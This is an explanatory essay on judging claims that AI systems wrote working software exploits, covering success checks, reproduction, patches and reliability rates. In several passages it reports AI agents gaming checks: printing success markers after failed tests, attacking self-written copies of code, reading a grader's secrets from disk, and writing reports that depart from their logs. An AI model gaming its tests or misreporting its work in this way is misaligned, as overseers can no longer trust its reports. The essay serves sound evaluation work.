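In the hardest scenario, a sandbox blocked the command line, so Heelan asked for an exploit that would write specific text to a specific file. He also removed QuickJS's functions for handling files, because a script could have used them to write the file without an exploit.

The agents produced more than 40 different exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four. Heelan had set the conditions before the agents began, so nobody had to argue afterwards about whether an exploit was good enough. The usual budget was 30 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) per run, but GPT-5.2 needed 50 million for the hardest scenario. If a question had fixed the budget at the usual limit, GPT-5.2 would have solved five.

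Heelan was careful not to overgeneralize the result. QuickJS has at most about a tenth as much code as the engines in Chrome and Firefox, and the exploits used known gaps in the protections. He thought models could probably exploit the larger engines too, but wrote that nobody could be sure without trying. The later V8 results have answered part of that question, but only for the engine.

### "The latest version"

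Many questions would naturally ask for an exploit against "the latest version" of a product, but that version can change many times before the deadline. During the Firefox experiment by Ament and colleagues, six versions came out in less than six weeks.

Pwn2Own deals with this by setting the target at the contest. The organisers install the product on the latest, fully patched operating system, normally with default settings, and every flaw a contestant uses must be present in the installed version. A patch released the day before can therefore break an exploit that had worked for months. The organisers may also change the list of devices if a new model appears after they publish the rules. If an entry breaks some of the rules, they can accept it for a smaller prize. A yes-or-no question has no partial result, so its author has to decide in advance which departures from its terms are acceptable.

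Naming a version of the target makes a question clearer, but it also makes a Yes easier to reach as that version ages. KernelCTF identifies its targets by exact build, with labels such as "cos-93-16623.402.40". Under KernelCTF's earlier rules, Google upgraded the main target every two to four weeks. It kept another target, which had experimental defences, on one version for much longer, so that researchers would have more publicly known flaws to use against it. A forecasting question that names a version and stays open for a year gives an AI the same advantage. At the start, the AI may need a zero-day, but by the end the vendor may have published fixes for dozens of flaws in that version, and the AI can work from those.

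The vendor may also patch the flaw after the AI has written the exploit but before anyone has checked it. Under KernelCTF's procedure for this, a researcher runs the exploit on Google's live target to obtain a secret, then submits the secret with a hash of the exploit file. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file changes. The researcher reports the flaw to the kernel's maintainers within seven days and hands over the details only after the patch. Google can then use the hash to confirm that the file existed before the patch.

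Carlini and colleagues also published hashes for exploits they couldn't yet reveal. They acknowledged that a hash shows only that they had a file at the time, and that the file could be empty. The kernelCTF procedure is stronger because the secret from Google's machine is evidence that an exploit worked on a named build on a known date.

A forecasting question can apply the same principle by judging an exploit against the version that was current when the claimant submitted the hash. Otherwise, the question rewards companies for keeping the flaw secret, because a company that reports it promptly gets a No when the patch arrives before the resolver's test. The rule works only if the resolver can still obtain the old version, which is easy for Linux but often impossible for an online service that replaces its only copy. The criteria should also specify whether the submission or the test must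 happen before the deadline, since an exploit submitted on 28 December may not be tested until January.

Benchmarks change as well. ExploitGym had 898 tasks in May, but Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 lists 869. A question about "half of ExploitGym" would require 449 successes on the first version and 435 on the second.

### One exploit, three answers

Suppose an AI writes an exploit for an invented browser called Heron, and everyone agrees on the following facts. On 3 March, when Heron 20 is the current version, the exploit runs arbitrary code in a test of Heron's JavaScript engine alone. In the full browser, it takes over the process that displays the page, but the sandbox stops it from reaching the user's files. Heron 21 fixes the flaw on 10 March, and the resolver tests the exploit on 20 March.

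- **"The exploit runs code of its choice in the release build of Heron 20's JavaScript engine, tested outside the browser."** This resolves Yes. The patch makes no difference, because the question names the version.
- **"When a user opens a web page in Heron 20, with default settings on a fully patched Windows 11 laptop, the exploit reads a file in the user's documents folder."** This resolves No, because the exploit never gets out of the sandbox.
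- **"The exploit works on the latest version of Heron."** On Metaculus, administrators would probably annul this question, because the criteria don't say whether control of one page's process counts, or whether "latest" refers to 3 March or 20 March.

A forecaster who had predicted this exact exploit and its date could have gained points on the question about the engine, lost points on the one about the documents folder, and received no score on the last question.

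## What result shows that the exploit worked?

Everyone accepted the facts in the Heron example, but a resolver usually starts with a claim, and someone has to find out whether the exploit did what its author reports. That takes a success check, an observable test of whether an exploit worked. Designing one is harder than it sounds, because an AI that can't break into the target may still produce something that looks like a break-in. This can happen without any intent to deceive, often because the AI tested the wrong thing.

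### How a failed exploit can look like a success

An AI's own report of success is weak evidence. Oke, Kotalwar and colleagues (2026), in *ULYSSES*, tested AI agents on practice web applications with known flaws and let the agents decide which attacks had worked. A simple agent's reports of success were correct 19% of the time, and those of a more elaborate system, which explored several lines of attack at once, were correct 42% of the time. One exploit script in the paper shows how such errors can arise, because it treats any reply from the server as a success unless the reply contains one particular error message.

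*POC-GYM* (Gezgin, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three models from 2025 could write programs that would trigger 20 known vulnerabilities in Java software. A program passed the first check if it ran without errors and printed a success marker. It was supposed to print the marker only after confirming that the attack had worked, but the model wrote that confirmation step itself. In most runs, the program also had to reach a line of code that an automated analysis had picked as the likely site of the flaw.

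Of 338 runs, 116 passed this check. The researchers then recorded which lines of the Java software each program had executed and compared them with the known location of the flaw. Only 65 programs had reached it, and these covered 12 of the 20 vulnerabilities. The first check did worst when it relied on the marker without the extra condition, with 52 of 60 runs passing but only 22 reaching the flaw.

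Gezgin and colleagues read the 51 false successes and found several causes. Some programs already contained the expected result. Others attacked a copy of the flawed code that the model had written itself, which doesn't show that the attack works on the real software. Some printed the success marker even after their own test had failed. Some used a normal feature of the software to create the file that the attack was supposed to create, and some tried one function after another until something seemed to work. In other cases the model had started with a description too general to identify the flaw or an analysis that pointed to unrelated code.

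Even 65 may be too high, because a program can run flawed code without triggering the flaw. Newer models may make these mistakes less often, but a success check still has to exclude every one of them.

### Five parts of a sound check

Suppose someone without a booking claims to have a card that opens room 412. The hotel could test the claim in five steps, each with an equivalent in software.

The hotel first leaves a slip of paper with a number on it in the locked room and asks the claimant for the number. In software, the tester puts a secret in a file that the attacker has no permission to read. A crash won't reveal the secret, so this step excludes the claim that a crash was a break-in. It also excludes effects that anyone could produce with the software's normal features, but only if the tester has closed every legitimate route to the secret. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the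 file functions from V8's test program, as Heelan had from QuickJS. Lee and Brumley did the same in ExploitBench, to close off a cheat from an early prototype in which the AI could read the grader's secrets from the disk. (A grader is the program or person that applies the check.)

A tester can check that an exploit worked by having it retrieve a secret value from the target system. The tester should generate this value at random and change it for each test. Otherwise the claimant could guess it or learn it during an earlier attempt, then submit a program that merely prints it.

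Running the exploit on a fresh machine with the same vulnerable software, one the AI has never accessed, excludes successes that depend on changes the AI made to the original machine. An AI that has worked on a machine for hours may have changed a setting, left files behind or replaced a program that the test relies on.

If the claim is about a particular vulnerability, testers need to run the exploit on both the vulnerable version of the software and the patched version. The exploit should work on the vulnerable version and fail on the patched one. If it works on both, it doesn't depend on that vulnerability.

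Finally, someone reads the exploit's code, which can reveal shortcuts that the tester didn't think to block, such as attacking the testing equipment instead of the target. Of the five steps, this one depends most on the reader's skill, so it works better as an addition to the others than as a replacement for them.

Some targets need a different test from a planted secret. Smart contracts are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency, so Cheng and colleagues measured how much money an AI could steal from them in a simulation. For web applications, Oke and colleagues checked for eight kinds of effect, including a change to a chosen database record and access to an administrator-only page. They kept the AI on a separate machine and blocked it from contacting the programs that detected successful attacks, so only the target could send them a signal.

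A resolver needs to know which effect a claim is based on, because summaries often use a vaguer word. In its summary of its Linux work, for example, OpenAI wrote that the pipeline "validated" 948 vulnerabilities. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, reported that OpenAI's agents had built working exploits for all 948, each giving root access (full control of the machine). Both descriptions may be accurate, but "validated" could also describe a crash. The resolution of a question about working exploits should depend on whether a test showed root access for each flaw.

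### How Anthropic checked its N-day exploits

The N-day study that Anthropic published in June 2026 used all five parts of this check, though not all on the same target. Xiao and colleagues gave models security patches and asked them to exploit the flaws the patches had fixed.

The first set consisted of 18 patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine, which the researchers ran outside the browser. The models had no internet access. They received the public code changes and copies of the engine from before and after each fix. They first had to produce a crash, and each attempt at a full exploit then started from a crash that an earlier attempt had produced. An exploit counted only if it read a random secret from a file that JavaScript can't normally reach, and did so on the vulnerable version but not on the patched one.

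Mythos Preview wrote eight working exploits in a total of about 12 hours, the first in just under an hour. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote two, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 wrote one each.

The second set was harder because Microsoft doesn't publish the source code of Windows. The models had to work from compiled programs, along with an automated reconstruction of the code and Microsoft's short public advisories. All 21 vulnerabilities were in the Windows kernel, and the goal was to start as a user with few privileges and end as SYSTEM, an account with full control. Mythos Preview crashed the kernel through 18 of the vulnerabilities and reached SYSTEM through 8, at a cost of $15,700. No other model reached SYSTEM. Opus 4.8 assembled several of the necessary pieces but couldn't combine them, so it might have received credit under a looser check.

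The Windows grader worked in stages:

1. It compiled the AI's source code again and ran the result on a fresh virtual machine, a simulated computer that the AI had never touched.
2. It asked Windows which user was running before and after the exploit. It attached a new random value to each test, so that the AI couldn't print the expected answer in advance.
3. A second AI ran the exploit again and read both the code and the transcript. It looked for cheats, such as replacing the Windows command that reports the current user.
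4. The second AI also checked that the exploit used the assigned vulnerability and didn't depend on an unrealistic set-up.

This is strong evidence that the Windows exploits gained full control. The evidence that each one used the assigned flaw is weaker, because it rests on the second AI's reading. Xiao and colleagues don't mention running the Windows exploits on a patched kernel.

The Firefox check included a patched version, but it may not show which flaw an exploit used. The two copies of the engine came from successive Firefox releases, and a release usually contains many fixes. Fifteen of the 18 flaws were fixed in the same release, Firefox 148. If the AI had been assigned one of those flaws but exploited another, the exploit would still have worked on the old version and failed on the new one. The researchers used an AI agent and manual inspection to remove duplicates, so the total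 of eight different exploits is probably right, but a question about one named flaw would need a more precise test.

The comparison can also mislead if the patch moves parts of the program in memory. An exploit that relies on the old positions may then fail even though the patch didn't fix the flaw it uses. The cleanest test is to build the program twice from the same source, with a single fix as the only difference, and see where the exploit stops on the fixed copy. Anyone with the right tools can do this for Firefox, but a resolver would need Microsoft's help to do it for Windows.

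### A real exploit for a different flaw

ExploitGym shows how often an AI gets into the target without using the assigned vulnerability. Wang and colleagues treat capturing the secret "flag" as "necessary but not sufficient" for success, because AI judges must also find that the exploit used that vulnerability.

| Model | Flags captured | Through the assigned flaw | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69% |
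| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 42% |
| Three other models together | 38 | 23 | 61% |

Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 16 flags, but by 37 successes. A question on whether any AI would "exploit at least 200 ExploitGym tasks" would resolve Yes if flags counted, because two models captured at least 200, and No if the exploit had to use the assigned flaw.

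Wang and colleagues read some of the transcripts. In most of the cases they describe, the AI was studying the assigned flaw when it noticed a more useful one nearby and switched to it. More rarely, the AI concluded that the assigned flaw couldn't be exploited and searched for an entirely new way in. In both kinds of case the AI really did break in, unlike in the false successes in PoC-Gym.

Whether an exploit should count if it uses a different vulnerability from the intended one depends on the question. If the question is whether an AI can break into a given product, any vulnerability in that product should be enough. Finding a second flaw without help may even be more impressive, since the AI had to discover the flaw as well as exploit it.

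If a question is about a particular vulnerability, an exploit for a different flaw doesn't answer it. Someone may want to know how dangerous that vulnerability is, or how soon after a patch attackers will be able to use it. The choice of flaw also matters when comparing models, which is one reason Wang and colleagues included use of the assigned flaw in their main score. They also point out that old versions of software often contain several flaws, some of them already public. An AI asked for a zero-day exploit might therefore break in using a public flaw from its training data, which would not count as a zero-day exploit.

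Many exploits combine several flaws, so a question that names one flaw should also say how to treat combinations. A reasonable rule is to count an exploit if fixing the named flaw alone would stop it, even if the exploit also uses other flaws. A flaw in the testing equipment should never count. For example, an AI that escapes from the tester's virtual machine hasn't exploited the target in the question.

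Oke and colleagues acknowledge that their checks are "mechanism blind", meaning that exploiting any flaw would pass if it had the right effect. So when they told the AI which vulnerability to exploit, they also tested whether the attack used the expected part of the application and the expected kind of input. They left this test out when the AI had to find a flaw by itself, because any real exploit was then a valid discovery.

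### Checks that need no judge

KEX-bench, the kernel benchmark by Jang and colleagues, specifies each step towards control exactly, such as writing a particular value to a particular place in memory, so two graders who look at the same memory will reach the same verdict. The grader chooses a new random target for every run and inspects the kernel through a channel that the AI's program doesn't control.

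Scores are much lower when a task requires a specific result rather than just a crash. With no proof of concept to start from, Opus 4.6 triggered a confirmed memory fault in 21 of 25 Linux tasks but achieved the required result in only 14. GPT-5.3-Codex triggered a fault in 17 and achieved the required result in 3. A check that accepted crashes would have made the two models look much closer in ability.

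Jang and colleagues also tested the grader itself, and any resolver who relies on an automated grader should want to see such a test. They prepared 108 submissions for the Linux tasks and ran each one three times. Four were working exploits that the grader should accept. The other 104 included programs that printed a false claim of success, programs that only triggered the flaw, and answers copied from an earlier run. The grader gave the right verdict in all 324 runs. Jang and colleagues don't claim this proves the grader can't be fooled, and they did not run an equivalent test for Windows.

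A memory check can confirm that the AI changed the right value, but it can't show which flaw made the change possible. Because each task covers only one step, solving it wouldn't satisfy a question about gaining administrator rights.

ExploitBench applies the same approach up to running the attacker's code. At the top level, the exploit must make V8 perform an action that JavaScript provides no way to request, using a random value that changes each round, and it must succeed in all three rounds. The grader receives the results of the memory tests through a separate channel, so an exploit can't pass them by printing the right answer.

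Strict checks of this kind can reject real exploits. Lee and Brumley accept that their check gives too little credit to an exploit that works only some of the time. It also rejects exploits that run their code outside the part of the program being watched. They consider ExploitGym's flag better for counting how many flaws lead to any kind of code execution, and their own check better for measuring how close an AI has come to a realistic attack on a browser. Their check works only for V8, so anyone who wanted one for Firefox would have to design it from scratch.

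### What an AI judge can settle

Automated checks can't answer some questions about an exploit, most commonly which flaw it used. A person can work this out from the code and the transcript, but ExploitGym produced hundreds of transcripts. So Wang and colleagues used two AI judges, one based on GPT-5.5 and one on Claude Opus 4.6, and compared their judgments with those of human experts.

Two of the researchers independently reviewed 59 runs in which an AI had captured the flag, judging whether each exploit had used the assigned flaw, and then discussed their disagreements. Both were unsure about one run, which they set aside. The GPT-5.5 judge matched the human verdict on all 58 remaining runs, and the Claude judge matched it on 56. In the other two, the Claude judge accepted an exploit that had used an unrelated flaw.

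The two judges then assessed all 313 flags captured by the five models that Anthropic hadn't tested. They agreed on 294, and human reviewers decided the other 19. But Anthropic ran the trials of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, and only the Claude judge assessed those. Mythos Preview's score of 157 therefore comes from the more lenient judge alone.

A rough calculation suggests that this matters little for the ranking. The Claude judge wrongly accepted 2 of the 28 exploits that had used another flaw, or 1 in 14. It rejected 69 of Mythos Preview's captures. At the same error rate, it would have wrongly accepted about 5 others, and removing them would lower the score from 157 to 152. Because 28 cases are a small sample, the true error rate could be as high as about 1 in 4, which would lower the score to around 134, still ahead of GPT-5.5's 120. But the uncertainty could change how a question with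 a threshold of 150 resolves.

These results support using AI judges to decide which flaw an exploit used, but not whether the exploit worked, because a captured flag had already established that it worked in every run the judges saw. A judge that only reads a transcript depends on the AI's account of events, and Oke and colleagues' experiment shows how unreliable such accounts can be. The judge also can't detect what the transcript leaves out, such as advice a person gave the AI elsewhere.

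An AI judge also can't fix an unclear question. If the criteria leave unclear whether a second flaw counts, two judges may agree only because they made the same guess. AI judges are mainly useful because they can read hundreds of transcripts cheaply, but a forecasting question often depends on a single exploit. In that case, the resolver can run the exploit on a fresh machine and ask a human expert to read the code.

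## Who can reproduce the exploit, and what must they be given?

A success check is stronger evidence when someone other than the claimant runs it. In an independent reproduction, someone with no connection to the claimant runs the submitted exploit on their own copy of the target and sees the stated result. The verifier needs the skill to do this, a faithful copy of the target and, usually, more information than a public report contains.

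### Running an exploit again, or producing it again

People use "reproduce" for two tests. One is to run the finished exploit again, which shows whether it works on the stated target. The other is to give an AI the same task again and see whether it writes another exploit, which is evidence of what the AI can do. An exploit may pass the first test even if the AI that wrote it would fail in its next ten attempts at the task.

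In May 2026, the security company Calif announced that its researchers, with help from Mythos Preview, had written an exploit for Macs with Apple's M5 chip. The exploit gives an ordinary user full control of the machine despite Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE), a defence that relies partly on the chip. In July, Calif explained the two flaws but withheld the exploit, and invited people and AI systems to write their own.

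Suiche (2026), in *Calif MIE, Part I*, reported an attempt to reproduce the exploit with an AI agent running on Kimi K3, an open-weight model. After five days, the agent could change some of the kernel's memory but had not gained full control. This is hardly evidence against Calif's exploit, because the agent never had a copy of it. The attempt wasn't a fair repeat of Calif's work either, since Calif had a different model, three experts and a physical Mac, while the agent worked mainly on a virtual machine with a later version of macOS.

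The agent, which wrote the post itself, says there that models from Anthropic and OpenAI would have refused the job. Outsiders often can't repeat an AI's work because they don't have access to the model or because it refuses to help. They can run a finished exploit without the model, so a resolver who wants to know whether the exploit works should ask for the exploit itself.

### Why most public reports are not enough

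The best available base rate comes from *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2025). They collected 470,921 public reports of proofs of concept, then picked 150 vulnerabilities at random from those with at least one report. Security researchers tried to trigger each vulnerability using only what the reports contained, and succeeded with 42 (28.0%). When they could also use their own knowledge and tools to fill the gaps, the total rose to 118 (78.7%).

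The paper's abstract mentions eight participants, but the description of the experiment has ten, in two groups. Each group tried all 150 vulnerabilities, and the groups compared results. Ten is probably right, because each person had 30 vulnerabilities, so each group needed five people to cover all 150.

Missing information caused most of the trouble. Dang and colleagues used an automated tool to check about 456,000 reports for their important parts. The software version appeared in 81.6% of reports, the test platform in 72.3% and the steps for triggering the flaw in 58.0%, but a success check appeared in only 0.8%. The researchers suggest that databases rarely ask for one and that many accept only text, which excludes screenshots and videos. Asking for information does seem to help, since all the reports in Bugzilla, a bug-tracking system with set fields for the operating system and version,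 had both.

For 22 of the 32 vulnerabilities that nobody could reproduce, the problem was setting up the vulnerable software rather than the writing. In some cases, the old version was no longer available.

These figures are only a rough guide to finished exploits, since the reports covered proofs of concept of every kind and vulnerabilities going back to 2003. The 83 vulnerabilities whose reports included code to run are a closer comparison. Participants initially reproduced 34 of them (41%, although the paper gives 51%) and eventually reproduced 79. Of the 67 vulnerabilities whose reports described manual steps, they initially reproduced 8 and eventually 39.

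A failed first attempt to reproduce an exploit is weak evidence against the claim, because first attempts fail for most genuine flaws too. Failure is much stronger evidence if it continues after the claimant has supplied everything and answered the verifier's questions.

Participants reproduced 76 vulnerabilities after the first attempt failed. For 27 of them, they combined several reports on the same flaw. For the other 49, they used a language model, which supplied missing details in 37 cases, diagnosed errors in 9 and rewrote the code for a different environment in 3. These repairs make sense if the aim is to confirm a flaw. But if a verifier's AI rewrites a submitted exploit until it works, nobody has shown that the submitted exploit worked, and the AI that wrote it may get credit for what the verifier's AI did.

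A verifier should first run the exploit unchanged, then record every change made after that. Correcting a file path or network address is harmless. If someone has to change how the exploit attacks the target, the criteria should count the submitted version as a failure, even if the repaired version succeeds.

### What a claimant should hand over

Most of the list follows from what went wrong in that study. The rest comes from the rules of Pwn2Own, the hacking contest, where winners must submit a technical paper with their exploit. A claimant should provide:

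- the exploit's source code and any compiled files, exactly as they were when the exploit worked
- the target's version, build, settings and hardware, and a way to obtain the same software
- anything that must be true before the attack begins, such as an account on the machine
- the steps for running the exploit, preferably a single command
- the success check, with the expected result and how long it takes
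- an explanation of each flaw and the order in which the exploit uses them
- an unedited log of a successful run

A ready-made copy of the target saves a lot of work. In the study by Dang and colleagues, several of the reports that succeeded immediately came with one. But the claimant could have weakened that copy, perhaps by accident. The verifier should build the target from the vendor's official release where possible, and use the claimant's copy only to investigate any differences in behavior between the two.

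AI systems can write much of this package. In *AXE*, Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built a system of AI agents around GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and tested it on 40 known vulnerabilities in web applications. The system received each application's source code and the type and location of the flaw. It exploited 12 of the 40 and wrote a report on each success. The researchers then followed the reports in fresh environments. Eleven of the 12 reports included a success check and instructions that led to the expected result.

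The remaining report came from a system that had exploited the vulnerability. The system's log contained the right commands, but the report departed from the log and added steps that didn't work. A verifier with only the report would have concluded that the exploit had failed. This is a good reason to insist on the original files and log as well as the AI's summary.

Eleven out of 12 can't be compared fairly with 28%, because Sajadi and colleagues had ready-made copies of every application and so avoided the most common cause of permanent failure in the other study. They also reran their own system's exploits, so this was not independent reproduction. The count may overstate how useful the success checks are. In the paper's shortened example, the part labelled as verification repeats the command that creates an administrator's account but doesn't explain how to confirm that the account has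 an administrator's powers.

### Who should run it

No single verifier is best for every claim. The table is a rough comparison of the main candidates.

| Verifier | Independence | Skill | Access to the target | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected vendor | Usually unconnected with the claimant, but may want to play down the problem | Knows the product best | Complete, including old versions | May say nothing until a patch is ready |
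| Contest organiser | High | High | Supplies its own targets | Minutes on the day, months between contests |
| Government institute | High, unless it works closely with the claimant | Varies | Good, though it may need the vendor's help | Often slow, and may not publish |
| Academic team | High, unless the claimant funds it | Varies with the target | Easy for open-source software | Weeks or months |
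| Contracted firm | Depends on who pays | High, if chosen for the target | Can buy most products | Days or weeks |
| Resolver | High, unless betting on the question | Often low | Whatever anyone can buy or download | Fast for simple targets |

A vendor has little reason to exaggerate an attack on its own product, so its confirmation is strong evidence that the exploit works. Its silence is very little evidence either way. This reasoning does not hold when the vendor is also the claimant. For example, Google makes both the Chrome browser and the Gemini models, so its confirmation that Gemini had exploited Chrome would not be independent.

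A firm that a claimant pays to test an exploit may feel pressure to confirm that it works, since the claimant can hire a different firm next time. The forecasting platform could reduce this pressure by choosing the firm itself and requiring that the claimant pay in advance and that the result be published, whatever it is.

An academic team may be a realistic choice. In the study by Dang and colleagues, postdoctoral researchers and students with at least three years' experience in security needed an average of three hours per vulnerability when the report supplied code. That doesn't count the time to set up the software, and a browser or kernel exploit would probably take longer. The resolver could reproduce an exploit alone if the target is open-source software and the success check is automatic, but would need help with something like a locked phone.

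The question should name a verifier, and a substitute in case the first declines, before any claim appears. Otherwise the claimant may choose a friendly verifier, or forecasters may argue over who should verify the claim after they know which answer would benefit them.

### What a patch or a CVE number proves

A vendor's patch or a CVE number is good evidence that a flaw exists, but it doesn't show that anyone has a working exploit, because vendors also fix flaws that have never done more than crash a program.

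CVE-2026-28952 may not be the flaw that the M5 exploit used. Apple credited Calif, together with Claude and Anthropic's researchers, for reporting this kernel flaw when it released macOS 26.5 in May 2026. Calif announced the exploit three days later, on 14 May. AI Beat (2026) linked the two, reporting that the exploit used this flaw and that macOS 26.5 had fixed it.

Both statements were wrong. A member of Calif wrote on Hacker News that the patched flaw "has nothing to do with our recent MIE attack", which used two other flaws that Apple had not yet fixed. A technical post on the website ironPeak makes the same distinction. A resolver who accepted Apple's patch and credit as proof of the exploit would have answered Yes because of an unrelated flaw.

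Official descriptions can also make a flaw sound less serious than it is. In its notice for CVE-2026-28952, Apple said only that an app might cause the system to shut down unexpectedly, but according to ironPeak, the flaw was more than a crash bug. So a notice that describes only a crash doesn't rule out an exploit, just as a patch doesn't show that one exists.

### From registration to disclosure at Pwn2Own

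Pwn2Own is a good model for checking an exploit without publishing it. The procedure below comes from the Zero Day Initiative's rules for the October 2026 contest in Ireland.

Contestants register in advance for each target they plan to attack, up to five. Registration for the October contest closed on 1 October, or earlier if 80 registrations came in. Contestants also had to have earned at least $15,000 from the organiser's bounty programme, although the organiser could admit up to ten who had not. The Zero Day Initiative's rules for the May contest had neither the earnings requirement nor the cap on registrations. An AI company with no history of selling flaws to the organiser would have found it harder to enter in October than in May.

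The organiser supplies the target and draws the order of the contestants at random. A contestant must attend in person and start the attack with a single command. After that, the contestant may not touch the exploit except to demonstrate the result. For example, copying a stolen password from one stage of the attack into the next counts as a failure.

Each contestant gets three attempts of ten minutes each. All three must fit within 30 minutes, not counting the time to set up the device, though the organiser can allow extra time for problems such as a broken network connection. After a failed attempt, the contestant may use some of the remaining time to modify the exploit. The version that works may therefore differ from the one the contestant brought, so anyone relying on the result should ask for the file the contestant handed over afterwards.

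The winner must immediately give the organiser a working exploit, recordings of the network traffic and the technical paper. The organiser disqualifies any entry without the paper. The organiser tells the vendor about the flaws and techniques and keeps the exploit.

This procedure gives strong evidence that an exploit works, because the organiser controls the target and watches the attack. It is a witnessed demonstration, since the contestant starts the exploit. It becomes an independent reproduction if the organiser runs the submitted file again without the contestant. The result is not evidence that an AI wrote the exploit. The paper must explain the flaws and how the exploit uses them, but it need not describe how the contestant found the flaws or wrote the exploit.

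The contests' dates and categories seriously limit their use for forecasting. In 2026, the May contest included browsers and macOS, but the October one did not. Someone who finished a Firefox exploit in June would have been too late for the first and had no category to enter in the second.

### Exploits that are too dangerous to publish

A resolver doesn't need to see an exploit to rely on a test of it. The claimant can give the whole package to a verifier in confidence, and the verifier can publish a short statement that would be little use to an attacker. The statement should name the exact target, the result, the number of runs, any changes to the exploit and who paid for the test. It should also include a hash of the file, so that anyone can later confirm which exploit the verifier ran.

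A claimant can also publish a hash before any test, as researchers in Google's kernelCTF programme submit one before they reveal their exploits. For a forecasting question, the hash should cover the whole package, including the transcript and the success check. If it covers only the exploit, the claimant can afterwards rewrite the account of how the AI developed the exploit or decide what counts as success.

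Hashes have two weaknesses. First, a claimant could publish hashes of 20 exploits and reveal only the one that works. This doesn't matter if the question is whether any working exploit exists, but it would make an AI look far more reliable than it is. A claimant should therefore say how many files it has hashed and account for all of them. Second, a claimant may never reveal a file. The criteria should set a date after which a hash no longer counts unless the claimant has revealed the file or a verifier has already checked it privately.

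A question should have one deadline for the exploit and a later one for the evidence, because responsible researchers wait for a patch before they publish. With a single deadline, a company that finds an exploit in the final month must choose between endangering users by publishing before a patch and letting the question resolve No.

### The evidence for the macOS exploit

Calif's exploit is a useful test of such rules because the company was precise about its claim and careful with the details. The exploit targeted macOS 26.4.1 (build 25E253) on a physical M5 machine with MIE enabled in the kernel. This target specification is better than most, and a resolver could have copied it almost word for word.

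Calif provided much less evidence. It had found the flaws on 25 April and had a working exploit by 1 May. It released a video with its announcement, but outsiders can't run the exploit from a video. Calif gave Apple more, delivering a 55-page printed report in person at the company's headquarters.

Calif could have entered the contest instead. Registration for the May event was open until 7 May, and the organiser offered $60,000 for an exploit that gained higher privileges through the macOS kernel. A win would have provided independent witnesses, but it might not have settled the claim about the M5 chip, because the public rules don't specify the hardware for that target.

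On 27 July, Blazakis, Dang and Maine (2026) provided more evidence in *Apple MIE Exploitation Challenge*. They explained how both flaws worked and reported that Apple had fixed them in macOS 26.6. They planned to present the full exploit on 5 August at Black Hat, a security conference, and to publish the complete report afterwards. (This is Bruce Dang of Calif, not the lead author of the study of public reports.)

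The report doesn't seem to have appeared by the end of September. It is not among the Apple research that Calif listed on its website from August to 30 September, or in Calif's newsletter posts from those two months. It may have come out later or somewhere else.

| Date in 2026 | What became public | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May | Exact target, claimed result and a video | A clear claim, with nothing for outsiders to run |
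| 27 July | Explanation of both flaws, and news of Apple's fixes | The flaws are real |
| 4 August | The AI agent's partial success, from Suiche | At least one flaw gives some control over kernel memory |
| 30 September | No full report in Calif's listings | Nothing either way |

The exploit very probably works. Named researchers made an exact claim, Apple fixed the flaws, and Calif arranged to show the exploit to an audience full of people who could spot a fake. But in its two announcements, Calif doesn't mention anyone outside the company running the exploit or say whether Apple did, so independent reproduction remains unconfirmed.

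Suppose a forecasting question had asked whether anyone would write such an exploit by 30 June 2026. If the criteria accepted the developer's own announcement, it would have resolved Yes on 14 May. If they required a public report by the same deadline, it would have resolved No, and allowing three more months for the report would probably not have changed that. If they accepted a private check by a named verifier, the question could have resolved Yes in May without publicly revealing anything about the flaws, provided Calif handed over the exploit and it worked.

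## How often must the exploit work?

Under any of those rules, Calif's exploit could have resolved the question Yes by working once. A single success in front of a competent witness shows that an exploit can work, but not how often it would work on other machines or whether the AI that wrote it could write another. Claims often include a percentage that seems to answer these questions, but it is easy to misread because people use "reliability" for two different rates.

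### Two rates that claims confuse

Exploit reliability is the share of runs in which one finished exploit succeeds. Development success rate is the share of an AI system's attempts, each started from scratch, that end in a working exploit. Using "run" for the exploit and "attempt" for the AI helps keep the two measures distinct, though many researchers use the words interchangeably.

Suppose an AI makes 100 attempts to write an exploit for the invented browser Heron. Ninety-nine fail, and the other produces a file that works in all 50 test runs. The development success rate is 1%, but the exploit's reliability is probably close to 100%. A second AI might produce an exploit in all 100 attempts, but each exploit works in only one run out of 20. Its development success rate is 100%, and the reliability of its exploits is 5%. The first AI is more dangerous to Heron's users, because anyone who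 has the reliable file can copy it and use it on any number of machines.

Mythos Preview succeeded in 181 of 250 attempts to develop an exploit for Firefox's engine, a success rate of 72%. That rate doesn't measure how often any one of those exploits works.

*Playing for K(H)eaps* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses "reliability" for finished exploits, some of which might work once in a hundred tries. Jang and colleagues use "repeated-run reliability" for the number of tasks an AI solves when it starts again from scratch. *MobileCybench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on mobile apps, uses "reliably" to describe an agent producing a working exploit a second time.

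*Aftershock* (Shehada and Qian, 2026) reports both rates. Shehada and Qian gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol public fixes for the Linux kernel and asked it to exploit the flaws they repaired in Android, which is built on Linux. The AI had to start from an ordinary app and gain full control of the device. It triggered 38 flaws and wrote working exploits for 17 of them, a development success rate of 45%. Shehada and Qian then ran each exploit ten times, each time on a freshly started virtual device, and found a median reliability of 90%.

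The paper's abstract gives that 90% next to another result, that "12 of 14 trials succeed" on Google's Pixel phones. Each trial was an attempt by the AI to adapt an exploit to a phone, so 12 of 14 is another development success rate. A reader could easily misread it as meaning that the exploits work on real phones about 86% of the time. One exploit that had worked in only one of its ten runs on the virtual device counts as a success on both phones it was adapted for.

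The two rates also affect each other, because a grader has to decide whether each attempt produced a working exploit. If the grader runs each file once, a file that works half the time has a 50% chance of being graded a failure. ExploitBench's top level requires success in three rounds out of three, so it would reject an exploit with 80% reliability about half the time. Shehada and Qian's grader was less strict, because the AI could revise a failed exploit and submit it again.

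### Why a sound exploit can fail

A correct exploit can still fail by chance, often because of timing. A computer does many things at once, and some flaws appear only when two of them happen in a particular order within a tiny fraction of a second. In the hotel, a forged card might open room 412 only if the lock is resetting its clock at the exact moment it reads the card.

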